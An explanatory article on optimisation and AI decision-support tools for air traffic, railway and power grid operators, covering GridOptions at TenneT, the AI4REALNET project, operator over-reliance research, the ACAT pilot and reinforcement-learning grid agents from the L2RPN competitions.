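# AI planning tools with human operators in air traffic, railways and power grids: safety and assurance

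## How an optimiser and a human operator share a planning task

Air traffic services, railways and electricity grid companies each run a shared network with limited capacity, and employ trained operators to decide who uses which part of it and when. They are now introducing software that searches for a plan (routes and departure times, a timetable, a set of switching actions) and gives it to an operator, who may accept, change or reject it.

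An optimiser is a program that searches many possible plans for those that score best on stated goals within stated limits. Some optimisers use machine learning, but many do not. The operator is the person who decides. Operators here are air traffic controllers and flow managers, train dispatchers and timetable planners, and engineers in grid control rooms. A decision-support tool informs or advises the operator and leaves the action to them.

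Nobody can guarantee that every plan will be good, so it matters a lot whether the operator notices a bad one. That depends heavily on the job and the time available.

### The three jobs

Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team. The controller maintains separation, the minimum distance between aircraft, which in en-route airspace under radar is typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A predicted breach is called a conflict, and the controller resolves it by changing an aircraft's height, heading or speed. Flow managers work further ahead, delaying departures or rerouting flights so that no sector receives more traffic than its controllers can monitor. The SMART system is a tool for this work in United States airspace. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi,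 Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies controllers' ability to monitor traffic as the main constraint on airspace capacity, ahead of the space needed to keep aircraft apart.

A railway timetable planner fits trains onto track well in advance, keeping a headway between successive trains, which is the minimum gap in time or distance between one train and the next on the same line. When a delay, a broken signal or short-notice maintenance disrupts the timetable, a dispatcher has to solve the problem again by changing a train's speed, path or platform. On a dense network, holding one train at a junction can delay others a long way off. Still, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that a bad rescheduling decision should cause delays rather than a collision, because the signalling works independently of the dispatcher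 and the software.

A grid engineer cannot send electricity down a chosen line. Current divides among the available paths according to physics, so the engineer can only change the paths or what flows in and out. Congestion occurs when more power flows through a line or transformer than it can safely carry. An overloaded line heats up and expands until automatic protection disconnects it. Its share of the power then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Transmission system operators (TSOs), the companies that run the high-voltage grid of a country or region, guard against this with a rule called N-1 security. The grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component, so it can fail the rule even when no line is currently overloaded.

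To relieve congestion on a power grid, engineers can ask power stations to produce more or less, use batteries, limit consumption, or change the grid topology (how lines and substations connect). *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), from the French transmission system operator RTE, reports that engineers think of an action, mostly from experience, then enter it by hand into a simulator to see whether it works.

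### What the optimiser does

Someone first has to write the planning task as a mathematical problem. The variables are the choices, such as each flight's departure time, the order of trains at a junction, or the position of each switch. The constraints rule out certain combinations, such as two trains running closer than the minimum headway. The objective scores each plan, for instance by total minutes of delay. If $X$ is the set of plans that satisfy every constraint and $f(x)$ is the score of plan $x$, the optimiser searches for the $x$ in $X$ with the best $f(x)$.

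This is hard because there are so many possible plans. If twelve trains are waiting for one stretch of single track, a dispatcher could send them through in $12! = 479{,}001{,}600$ different orders, and looking at one order per second would take about fifteen years. Thirty switches with two positions each give $2^{30}$ configurations, just over a billion. Fifty flights with four possible departure slots each give $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$. The constraints may forbid most of these, but someone still has to find the ones that remain. Operators cope by recalling what worked last time and trying a handful of candidates. That is often good enough, but Marot and colleagues warn that the usual solutions might stop working as the energy transition changes the pattern of power flows.

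Optimisers do not try every plan either. Some prove that a whole group of plans cannot beat the best one found so far, and discard the group without checking each plan in it. Others start from an acceptable plan and improve it step by step until time runs out. They return a good plan but do not prove that it is the best.

A plan that is optimal in the optimiser's mathematical model can still be wrong for the railway, because the model leaves things out. The operator may know some of what is missing.

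### Ways of steering the search

Interactive optimisation is a way of working in which software proposes plans and a person steers, edits, compares or rejects them. The basic loop, as Kuroki and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, describe it, is that the system revises its weights, constraints or other parameters after the user's feedback and then solves the problem again. A 2015 review by Meignan and colleagues sorted the methods into families, and Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, list five of them:

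- trial and error, where the user changes the settings and reruns the optimiser from the start
- re-optimisation, where the user edits the plan and the optimiser repairs the rest around the edits
- multi-objective methods, where the user balances conflicting goals
- evolutionary methods, where the user judges candidate plans and the optimiser breeds new ones from them
- human-guided search, where the user directs the search itself towards promising regions

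Adjusting weights is the most familiar form of control, but it can leave some efficient plans out of reach. Most planning jobs have several objectives, such as punctuality and fuel, and no plan is best on all of them. A plan is efficient (or Pareto-efficient) if no other plan does better on one objective without doing worse on another. An operator can choose among efficient plans by giving each objective a weight and adding up the weighted scores. Suppose three plans are scored out of ten on punctuality and fuel, and A gets (10, 0), B gets (0, 10) and C gets (4, 4). All three are efficient. With weight $w$ on punctuality and $1-w$ on fuel, A scores $10w$, B scores $10(1-w)$ and C always scores 4. Whatever $w$ is, either A or B scores at least 5, so the operator never sees C, the compromise.

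Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that weighted sums generally reach only some of the efficient outcomes, while suitable target-based methods can reach all of them. For example, if the operator asks for 5 on each objective and the optimiser minimises the worst shortfall, it chooses plan C. ParetoChat is a newer kind of interface in which a language model translates plain-language requests into the optimiser's settings. When Ceyhan tried it on courier assignments at a food delivery company, the language model sometimes mistranslated what the user wanted. Ceyhan therefore shows users the settings so that they can correct them, which seems like the minimum for a control room.

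If a dispatcher knows that a platform is out of use but the model does not include that fact, changing the weight on punctuality will not fix the plan. The dispatcher has to add a constraint. Zhang, Pazour and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Human Enrichment and Refinement in Interactive Optimization*, distinguish users who adjust values in a fixed model from users who enrich the model with new constraints or objectives. Of the 28 papers they reviewed, 21 treated the user purely as an adjuster. In all 28, users answered the same type of question in every round. So there is least research on enrichment, which is probably where an experienced operator has most to contribute.

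Editing the plan directly avoids part of this problem, since the operator can move a train without explaining why. Choosing from a set of plans requires even less from the operator. The GridOptions tool, for example, offers Dutch grid operators several switching plans and lists the advantages and drawbacks of each. However, the operator can choose only from the plans that the optimiser shows.

People can also help an optimiser search for better plans. *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) reports user experiments in four domains, which found that human guidance could improve the results of tabu search. This method refines a plan through small changes while avoiding moves that would undo recent ones. Optimisers have become much faster since then, so it is unclear how much human guidance would still help.

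### Days, hours and minutes

A flow manager may receive a proposed plan up to seven days before the flights depart, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that this leaves ample time to review it. The controller who handles those flights decides within minutes. Railway dispatchers have minutes to respond to an accident or a technical failure, and up to a few hours to route trains around a temporary obstruction.

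Grid operators use the term "last time to decide", which Mussi and colleagues define as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a forecast shows that a line will overheat and disconnect at 15:00, the last time to decide is 14:50 for switching that takes ten minutes, and noon for starting a power station that needs three hours. An operator who studies one plan for forty minutes may therefore run out of time to choose the alternatives.

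The same tool can be easy to supervise in one use and nearly impossible in another, depending on how much time the operator has. Given a day, the operator can run simulations, phone a colleague and request a different plan from the optimiser. An operator who has three minutes to accept, change or reject a plan may in practice only be able to accept it or fall back on habit.

### Relying too much and too little

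Over-reliance means following or trusting a tool when the available evidence shows that it is wrong or has stopped working. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a tool when it is right. Over-reliance leads to commission errors, where an operator acts on wrong advice, such as by approving a switching plan that overloads a line, and omission errors, where an operator misses a problem because the tool did not point it out. Commission errors are easier to study because the experimenter only has to give a bad recommendation and see who follows it.

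Even without time pressure, an optimiser is hard to judge, because a user can usually tell which of two plans is better but can't easily know whether a third, much better one exists. Liu and colleagues tested how this affects trust. They asked 28 people, mostly students and researchers, to rate software that planned routes for travelling electricians. One version gave near-optimal routes and the other gave routes 30% worse. For half of the ratings, participants also watched the intermediate plans and a chart of the total distance falling. Watching raised their trust in the poor version but not in the good one, and one participant called the falling line "always a good sign at least". Familiarity with optimisation made almost no difference.

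The experimenters had scaled the chart so that the line fell at a similar slope for both versions, because people in the pilot were quick to judge quality by the slope. The display showed progress but not how far there was left to go, so the result is evidence against that kind of display, not against transparency in general. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues let users drag customers from one route to another and see the effect on distance. The users' trust then matched the software's real quality more closely, presumably because anyone who can improve a plan by hand in a minute learns something about the program that made it. None of this work involved professional operators or danger, and the researchers measured ratings of trust, which are not the same as decisions to accept a plan.

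*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervision fails. It is about process plants, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

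Operators also take over badly, because skills fade without use and someone who has not been controlling the process has no current picture of it. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

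Bainbridge's most awkward point for optimisers is that a person asked to check the computer's decisions has an impossible task. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than people and takes more into account. The person cannot follow the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decision, there is no obvious reason why it should be strong enough to check it.

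Checking a plan against known limits is far easier than finding the plan. A grid engineer can simulate a proposed switching plan and see whether any line overloads without knowing how the software produced it. The engineer cannot easily see that the plan is mediocre, or that it breaks a limit missing from both the software and the simulator. Approving each plan keeps a person busier than watching a dial, although approval can become something like watching if the plans are nearly always fine. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to do the checking as well.

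In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter and colleagues found that the technology had become faster and more reliable over three decades, but the ironies remained. Marot and colleagues rank over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks of an AI assistant in control rooms.

Researchers have since studied how the risk varies with the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from highlighting information to choosing and carrying out an action. The best-known claim is the lumberjack effect (the higher the tree, the harder it falls), which holds that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it functions but makes things worse when it fails. The meta-analysis behind the claim pooled 18 experiments and found the harm most likely once automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions, as an optimiser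 does when it proposes a plan. Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the effect carries over to complex real work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this challenge did not properly test it. Designers can reasonably assume the trade-off by default, but it is not a reliable basis for predicting what will happen in a particular control room.

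### AI4REALNET and its three modes

One European Union project, AI4REALNET, studies all three sectors together. Its partners include RTE and the TSO TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and the Portuguese air navigation company NAV Portugal. Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out the project's conceptual framework, which has three modes of interaction:

- In AI-assisted full human control, the software gathers and combines information and may suggest good directions, and the operator carries out every action.
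- In joint decision-making, human and AI can each observe, decide and act, and each has to know what the other is doing. The framework also places here specific proposals that the operator can accept, reject or modify.
- In full AI-based control, the software runs simple functions on its own and the operator directs them, stepping in at a finer level when something breaks.

The modes overlap, since a tool that suggests several plans could fit either of the first two. European aviation regulators sort AI into broadly similar levels.

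Bainbridge's objection applies directly to full AI-based control, which relies on a person to step in when they are least practised. Mussi and colleagues, who also belong to the project, accept that passive supervisors lose vigilance and skill. They propose making the operator a "director" who instructs AI agents throughout the work. The idea is sensible, but they argue for it from human-factors principles and report no trial of it in a control room.

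Testing is under way in simulation, using Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project's year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust. Use in working control rooms is less advanced. GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools to reach a control room, offers only AI-assisted full human control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more advanced mode.

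## GridOptions: choosing switching plans for the Dutch high-voltage grid

TenneT, the Dutch TSO, is short of capacity in part of its 110 kV grid. Land there is cheap, so developers keep asking to connect solar parks, and power now flows in patterns the operators are not used to. Elsewhere in the Netherlands, congestion has also stopped customers from getting new connections, delayed maintenance and raised the cost of redispatch, in which the grid company pays power stations to change their output. Rearranging the connections inside substations costs far less, and TenneT built GridOptions to search the possible arrangements. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version in enough detail to follow a plan from the first calculation to the operator's screen.

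### The planning task

Each evening, TenneT's operators check whether the grid would remain N-1 secure under the next day's forecast flows. GridOptions supports this check. Because the operators are planning a day ahead, they can wait about an hour for an answer.

The first version covers nine substations. Inside a substation, lines attach to thick conductors called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins one busbar to another. When an operator opens the coupler, the substation becomes two separate points on the network and the current redistributes over the surrounding lines. Each substation has several configurations, and a topology specifies one for each of the nine substations. A plan gives the topology for every hour of the day.

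GridOptions scores plans on five objectives:

- the loading of the lines with everything in service
- their loading after the worst single outage (the N-1 loading)
- how often the topology changes
- how many couplers are open
- how much switching each change requires

The last three reflect operators' preference for a simple network that they rarely have to change, not concern about overloads. If the forecast allows it, operators will leave every coupler closed all day. The tool also has a hard limit of three open couplers at once, and each busbar in a split substation must keep at least two lines or transformers.

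### Calculating the flows

A load flow calculation works out how much power each line carries, given what every power station feeds in and every customer takes out. The accurate version, an AC load flow, solves nonlinear equations for voltage and power across the network. The approximate version goes by the name of DC load flow, although the grid still runs on alternating current. It assumes that voltages stay at their normal level and that lines lose no power. The flow from point $i$ to point $j$ is then

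$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

where $\theta$ is the voltage angle at each end (how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead or behind) and $x_{ij}$ is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current.

These equations are linear, so the software can update an old result instead of starting again. Suppose the network's geometry means that a neighbouring line picks up 40% of whatever a failed line carried. If the failed line carried 100 MW, the software multiplies that by this 40% factor to find that the neighbour's flow rises by 40 MW. It can use similar factors for splitting a busbar. GridOptions can therefore run DC load flows for every allowed topology in every hour, with and without each outage, after discarding topologies in which a single failure would cut off part of the network.

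DC results are less accurate than AC results. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 benchmarking report from Great Britain's electricity system operator, gives a typical gap of 1–2% between the two, with errors of up to about 25%.

### From topologies to plans

GridOptions still has too many topologies to build plans from, so it narrows them down with a step its developers call Tetris selection. For each hour, it keeps only topologies that stay within the loading limits, and it counts how many consecutive hours each one remains usable. It selects the longest-lasting topology first. It then finds the hour with the fewest selected topologies, adds the longest-lasting one available there, and repeats this until every hour has enough. It breaks ties by loading and the number of open couplers.

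This suits operators who dislike frequent switching. But a topology that works very well for two hours can drop out at this stage, and nobody looking at the final list of plans would know it had existed.

The next step puts the remaining topologies in sequence to form plans. An invented example has two topologies, A and B, and covers three hours. Each number is the highest N-1 loading on any line, as a percentage of that line's limit.

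| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 95 | 70 |
| B | 85 | 75 | 85 |

Switching plans can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each topology in each hour and arrows from every dot to both dots in the next hour. Each route from left to right is a plan. Its score is the sum of the hourly loadings plus 2 for each change of topology, and the lowest score is best. The best route to B in hour 2 starts in A and scores 70 + 2 + 75 = 147. Staying in B from the start scores 160, so that route can be dropped. The best route to A in hour 2 stays in A and scores 165. In hour 3, reaching A scores 147 + 2 + 70 = 219 from B or 235 from A, and the best route to B scores 232. The best plan is therefore A-B-A.

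GridOptions finds its routes with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method that discards a route to any point it has already reached by a better one. With 100 topologies for each of 24 hours, there are $10^{48}$ possible plans but only 230,000 arrows to check.

The answer depends on the charge for switching, and operators may disagree about what that should be. Four of the eight possible plans show what happens when it rises from 2 to 20:

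| Plan | Total loading | Worst hour | Changes | Cost at 2 per change | Cost at 20 per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-A-A | 235 | 95 | 0 | 235 | 235 |
| A-B-A | 215 | 75 | 2 | 219 | 255 |
| A-B-B | 230 | 85 | 1 | 232 | 250 |
| B-B-B | 245 | 85 | 0 | 245 | 245 |

When switching is weighted heavily, the shortest path is to stay in A all day. To cover the range of possible preferences, GridOptions draws many random sets of weights, one weight per objective, and solves the shortest-path problem for each set.

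A-B-B is a reasonable compromise, but it never comes first. A-B-A beats it when the charge is below 10 per change, and A-A-A beats it when the charge is above 10. This is the same weakness of weighted sums, and drawing more weights does not fix it. GridOptions partly makes up for it by saving several plans with the lowest weighted sums for each set of weights, and A-B-B shares second place at a charge of 2. B-B-B needs no switching, and its worst hour is ten points better than that of A-A-A, but it never comes first either because adding up the hours hides this difference. GridOptions would still include B-B-B, since the tool adds every topology that works all day as a separate plan.

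### Choosing which plans to show

This produces far more plans than an operator could read. GridOptions first clusters plans that move between the same topologies, whatever the timing, and then sorts the clusters by the substations involved, usually into four or five groups. From each group it takes the best plan on each objective, the best on average, and a few that change topology least often. That leaves about 20 to 30 plans for the day.

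Viebahn and colleagues describe this as a form of quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for a collection of solutions that are all good but work in different ways. An ordinary optimiser could return thirty near-copies of the best plan. A quality-diversity method groups plans by how they work, here by which substations switch and when, and keeps the best plan in each group.

Offering varied plans helps when the model has left something out, such as a crew working in a substation, because the operator can pick a plan that uses a different substation. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (2025) applies the same idea with a different algorithm, which generated valuable alternatives on every measure except the number of open couplers.

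GridOptions applies its diversity rule only after the search. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) builds diversity into the search by keeping the best solution in each category and generating new candidates from these. Its tests used the grids of two European operators, but only one moment of one historic day for each, and other moments on the same grid gave vastly different results. The scoring is also unsettled, since one operator wanted busbar failures in the calculation and the other's current evaluation left them out.

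The 20 to 30 selected plans then go through a full AC load flow in PowerFactory, the commercial simulator that TenneT already uses in operations. This catches plans that looked safe in the approximate calculation but overload a line in the accurate one. It cannot recover plans that the approximate calculation wrongly rejected, so the operator's list may still leave out better plans.

The operator sees the results in a web dashboard. Each plan has a block of rows showing, for every hour, the highest loading with and without an outage, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red cells mark loadings above warning thresholds. The dashboard also shows the plan with every coupler closed, for comparison. The operator can open a table of individual outages for any hour, and then a drawing of each substation with the switches that would move.

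The dashboard gives the operator a fair amount of information for checking a plan, but it cannot show whether the forecast is right. The first version also did not assess voltage deviations or the grid's dynamic stability in the seconds after a fault. The developers' list of future work includes providing more assurance that a given coupler can actually be switched.

### Results and the fixed shortlist

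Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one hour of the day. The plans were also better than those operators usually consider. These results are early, and the paper leaves a fuller analysis to a later article, without giving the number of days or the spread of outcomes.

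Whether a cut of this size is enough depends on how heavily the line would otherwise be loaded. A 15% cut brings a line heading for 115% of its limit down to about 98%. A line heading for 140% would still be at 112% after a 20% cut, so the operator would also need redispatch or another measure.

TenneT's first deployment in the control room used a fixed shortlist of plans. Each day the tool ran only the AC load flow on those plans, using the new forecast, and displayed the results. The search for new plans ran separately on historical days, and TenneT updated the shortlist about once a month after reviewing the new plans with the operators.

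One reason was computing time. The other was that an operator has to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, and 20 or 30 new plans every evening were too many to take in.

Each evening, the operator chooses among plans that colleagues have already examined without time pressure. The optimiser tests those plans against the next day's forecast rather than creating new ones. This seems much safer than asking someone to judge thirty new plans before the end of a shift, but on an unusual day the best plan may not be on the list.

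Faster computers will remove only one of the two obstacles, because operators will still need time to learn new plans. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that a new in-house platform has made TenneT's standard security checks at least ten times faster.

### Plans that a search can miss

*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure what a list of plans leaves out. The test case was one badly congested day on part of TenneT's grid. Each hour had between about 19,600 and 39,200 available topologies, which makes more than $10^{100}$ possible plans. With every coupler closed, N-1 loading was at or above 100% in all 24 hours and peaked at 144%.

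The exact algorithm relies on operators wanting few changes. A plan with five changes divides the day into six blocks, and there are only 33,649 ways to do that. For each block, the algorithm looks up the topology with the lowest worst-hour loading. It works through all the divisions, up to a fixed number of changes and open couplers, and finds every efficient trade-off between loading, open couplers, changes and hours spent away from the default topology. The search took under three minutes once the load flows were ready.

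About 164 million different plans could achieve the 83 distinct trade-offs. The best plans lowered the highest loading to roughly 80%, using three open couplers and five changes. Some plans removed every overload with a single change.

Groeneveld and colleagues also ran an evolutionary algorithm for 30 minutes. This type of algorithm improves a population of plans by recombining and altering them. The best version found 9 of the 83 trade-offs and no plan without overloads. An operator who saw only its output could reasonably have concluded that switching would not be enough that day and started paying for redispatch.

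The study covered only one day, used only DC load flows, and tested a different evolutionary algorithm rather than GridOptions. The exact method also cannot handle one of TenneT's objectives, the amount of switching needed between one topology and the next. Even so, the result is a strong argument for running an exact method offline, where possible, to find out which options the everyday tool misses.

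### Evaluative AI and the 2025 user study

In evaluative AI, software presents evidence for and against several options instead of making one recommendation that the user can only accept or reject. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, take the term from a 2023 paper by Miller and classify GridOptions as an example. They state that this approach draws on the operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the software.

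Showing several plans without recommending one is a plausible way to discourage operators from simply pressing accept, which is the easiest response to a single recommendation. The operator has to decide what matters that day and may notice a problem while comparing the plans. An operator who dislikes one plan can also choose another and keep using the tool.

However, all the evidence on the dashboard comes from one forecast and one model of the grid. If the forecast misses a cloud bank or a power station outage, every plan on the list will be wrong in the same way, and comparing them will not reveal the error. A hurried operator can also sort the table by loading and take the top row, which turns the list back into a single recommendation.

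The user study is inconclusive on this point. All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part, each in a separate session in the control room. They filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks with the dashboard. Three came back for a second session with broader tasks, followed by questionnaires on workload and usability. The researchers chose two of them for their excellent performance in the first session and the third for a weaker performance.

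Task success averaged 90 out of 100. Four operators made no mistakes, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Usability scored 91.7, and perceived workload scored zero. Trust scored 69.2, and operators reported little familiarity with AI tools and a neutral attitude to relying on them.

These are good scores for an interface, and the study reached the whole user group, which most such studies do not. But task success here means that an operator could find the right table and open the right drawing, not that the operator chose a good plan. The usability and workload figures come from three people, mostly picked for their skill with the tool, and a workload of zero suggests that the tasks were far easier than operators' work on a difficult evening. Several of the evaluators, including the lead author, also work for TenneT.

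More importantly, operators in the study never received a poor solution. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest including one in further tests. Without one, nobody could over-rely on the tool, so the study cannot show that evaluative AI reduces over-reliance. A proper test would give some operators a list and others a single recommendation, plant the same fault in both, and compare how many operators in each group catch it. Researchers have run experiments that gave air traffic controllers faulty advice.

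The three operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches a plan would move. The fixed shortlist was meant to create this familiarity, which saves time. But it would also make it easier to miss a plan that had changed since the last update, so the observation deserves a follow-up.

### ACAT, a recommender that its user ignored

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tested a tool that, by contrast, recommends a single sequence of actions when the loss of a component would push the grid past its limits. The AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT) uses a neural network and a corrective-action algorithm. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports on a pilot with one participant, who solved seven scenarios on a simulated grid, with and without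 ACAT. A shorter paper on the same experiment, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities.

He often ignored the advice. ACAT identified grid locations by number, while operators know substations by name, and he said that reading a recommendation took longer than solving the problem himself. In five of the seven scenarios, his trust in ACAT averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. Neither completion times nor the number of actions differed significantly, as one would expect if he was mostly working without ACAT.

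Much of his distrust of ACAT looks justified rather than a case of under-reliance, because its advice was often poor. It kept recommending that he cut off customers' electricity, which operators treat as a last resort, and he resolved the scenarios without doing so. It never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations.

In other cases the tool may have helped. One scenario took him 918 seconds with ACAT and 468 without, but with ACAT he needed about half as much intervention in the grid, on the researchers' scale, to solve it. He had already solved that scenario once, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

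His most instructive mistake was changing a tested plan without retesting it, which had little to do with ACAT's advice. In one scenario, he tested a set of actions that cleared every violation in the simulator. He then left out one of the actions on the live console, confident that the rest would be enough, and some violations remained. He would have seen this if he had simulated the shorter set first. A control room can guard against this kind of error by requiring a new check after every edit, however small.

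GridOptions was moderately trusted and easy to use, while ACAT was rejected, but the two tools differ in too many other ways to credit the list of options for this. ACAT was an early prototype, its user had one day of training on an unfamiliar grid, and some of the violations had a 15-minute limit. GridOptions was developed through regular sessions with its users, who know the grid and use the tool for a decision they make the evening before.

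### What operators do with the advice

For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight TenneT operators across two half-shifts and talked to four of them. The operators used GridOptions to compare its options with their own judgement. They also consulted many other sources, including market prices, maintenance schedules, the weather radar and the telephone.

A recurring problem was that the forecasts ran only every one to three hours and could disagree with live measurements. In one incident, an operator watching the live grid saw a line's loading reach 110%, but when he opened the forecast it showed no congestion. When the loading passed 120%, he tried two switching options in the simulator, and neither solved the problem. A tool that plans from the forecast would not have helped here, because the forecast didn't show the congestion.

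Koster's observations cover one working day, so they cannot show how often operators follow GridOptions or how often they are right to. They suggest that these operators habitually cross-check information, but it is unclear whether the habit would survive years of mostly good advice.

Operators also reject plans for reasons that are missing from the software's model. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) collected such reasons by showing proposed topologies to European operators and asking, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The answers became constraints for the optimiser, such as keeping voltage angles safe, coordinating with neighbouring grids and not creating new congestion elsewhere. This is a practical way to improve the model, and it means operators do not have to keep rejecting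 the same bad plans.

### Letting the operator answer back

An operator can filter the plans in GridOptions but cannot ask for a different one. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) present design work from 2025 that would allow this. They propose a different way of working for each planning stage, because forecasts are least certain when there is most time to plan.

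A day ahead, the operator would pick two diverging forecasts and request plans for each. The software would then test each set of plans against the other forecast to look for a plan that copes with both. During the day, the operator would fix one substation's configuration, ask the optimiser to improve the rest, and build a series of actions to take as the forecast becomes more certain. After a sudden outage, the operator would limit the search to one region and a few minutes of computing, and take a single plan.

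The day-ahead proposal addresses the weakness of evaluative AI described above, since plans tested on two forecasts no longer share all the same errors. It only helps if one forecast is roughly right. The real-time proposal instead moves towards a single plan under time pressure, where over-reliance is hardest to avoid.

Koster and colleagues turned these ideas into a prototype screen with a timeline covering the next 48 hours, but report no trial with operators. Other researchers are working on trained grid agents that warn the operator when the agents' confidence is low. Work published in 2026 on GridOptions and related tools has focused on the search, the constraints and the interface, and much less on whether operators notice a bad plan.

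### Use by other grid companies

NESO interviewed six suppliers and nine grid companies and counted 13 TSOs with topology optimisers that were "partially developed and operational". In most cases a support team runs the software and advises the control room. No company had fully built an optimiser into its control systems, and suppliers had put little work into screens that control-room operators could use.

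NESO cites a North American tool that saved $100 million in congestion costs. It estimates that combining two or three switching actions could save Great Britain a further 1–3% of balancing costs, or up to about £75 million a year. Studies that estimate savings of up to 50% assume more simultaneous switching than a control room could carry out.

NESO also found that operators were not apprehensive about AI tools that helped them with their work, contrary to a common assumption. Even so, it proposed a cautious timetable, with a DC-based tool and a dedicated support team by March 2028 and a complete system in April 2036.

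## Grid agents that warn the operator when they are unsure

GridOptions is a tool for planning the evening before, but when a line fails unexpectedly, operators may have only minutes to respond. Researchers are training agents for that situation. These are programs that read the state of the grid and choose an action at each step. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward for good results, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earned more.

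A trained agent can answer in a fraction of a second, but some of its answers will be bad. In 2021 RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, held a competition in which agents also had to warn the operator before they failed.

### The competitions and the simulator

The competition was part of the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) series, which ran every year from 2019 to 2023. Entrants submitted agents that operated a simulated grid in Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules for the 2021 edition, which used a third of a standard 118-substation test grid.

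Each step represents five minutes. The agent receives the flow on every line, the production and consumption at every point of the grid, and how long any line has been out of service. It can disconnect or reconnect a line, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or pay to change the output of power stations. There are more than 70,000 possible switching actions, but the agent can rearrange only one substation per step and cannot change the same equipment again for about 15 minutes.

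A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically, which can start a cascade. An "opponent" program also disconnects a line roughly once a day, for two to eight hours. The episode ends in blackout as soon as any substation loses some of its consumption, which is a much stricter definition of blackout than the everyday one. An agent completes the week if it avoids this for 2,016 steps.

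### Combining learning with search

The agent that won in 2022 adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go using a neural network to suggest moves and a search to look several moves ahead. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, first cut about 73,000 switching actions to the 2,000 that most often helped in a brute-force search. During training, AlphaZero's search tried sequences of these actions in the simulator and picked the one that kept the grid running longest, and the network learned to predict these choices.

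In use, the agent leaves the grid alone, or returns it to its default topology, while every line is below 98% of its limit. When any line reaches 98%, the neural network proposes actions and the agent simulates the most promising ones before choosing one. Dorfer and colleagues tested several versions on 52 weekly scenarios, with ten random variations of each. In the table, "curtailment" means limiting the output of wind and solar plants.

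| Method | Steps survived | Redispatch and curtailment per step |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% | none |
| Network's top suggestion, untested | 50.4% | none |
| Best of 25 suggestions after simulation | 65.3% | none |
| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 988 MW |
| Switching combined with redispatch and curtailment | 82.1% | 396 MW |

The combined agent needed 60% less redispatch and curtailment than the conventional method and kept the grid running longer. Simulating the network's suggestions mattered a great deal, since its first choice, used without simulation, did worse than trying every action by brute force (61.1%). In many of the weeks, even the best agent failed to keep the grid running until the end of the week.

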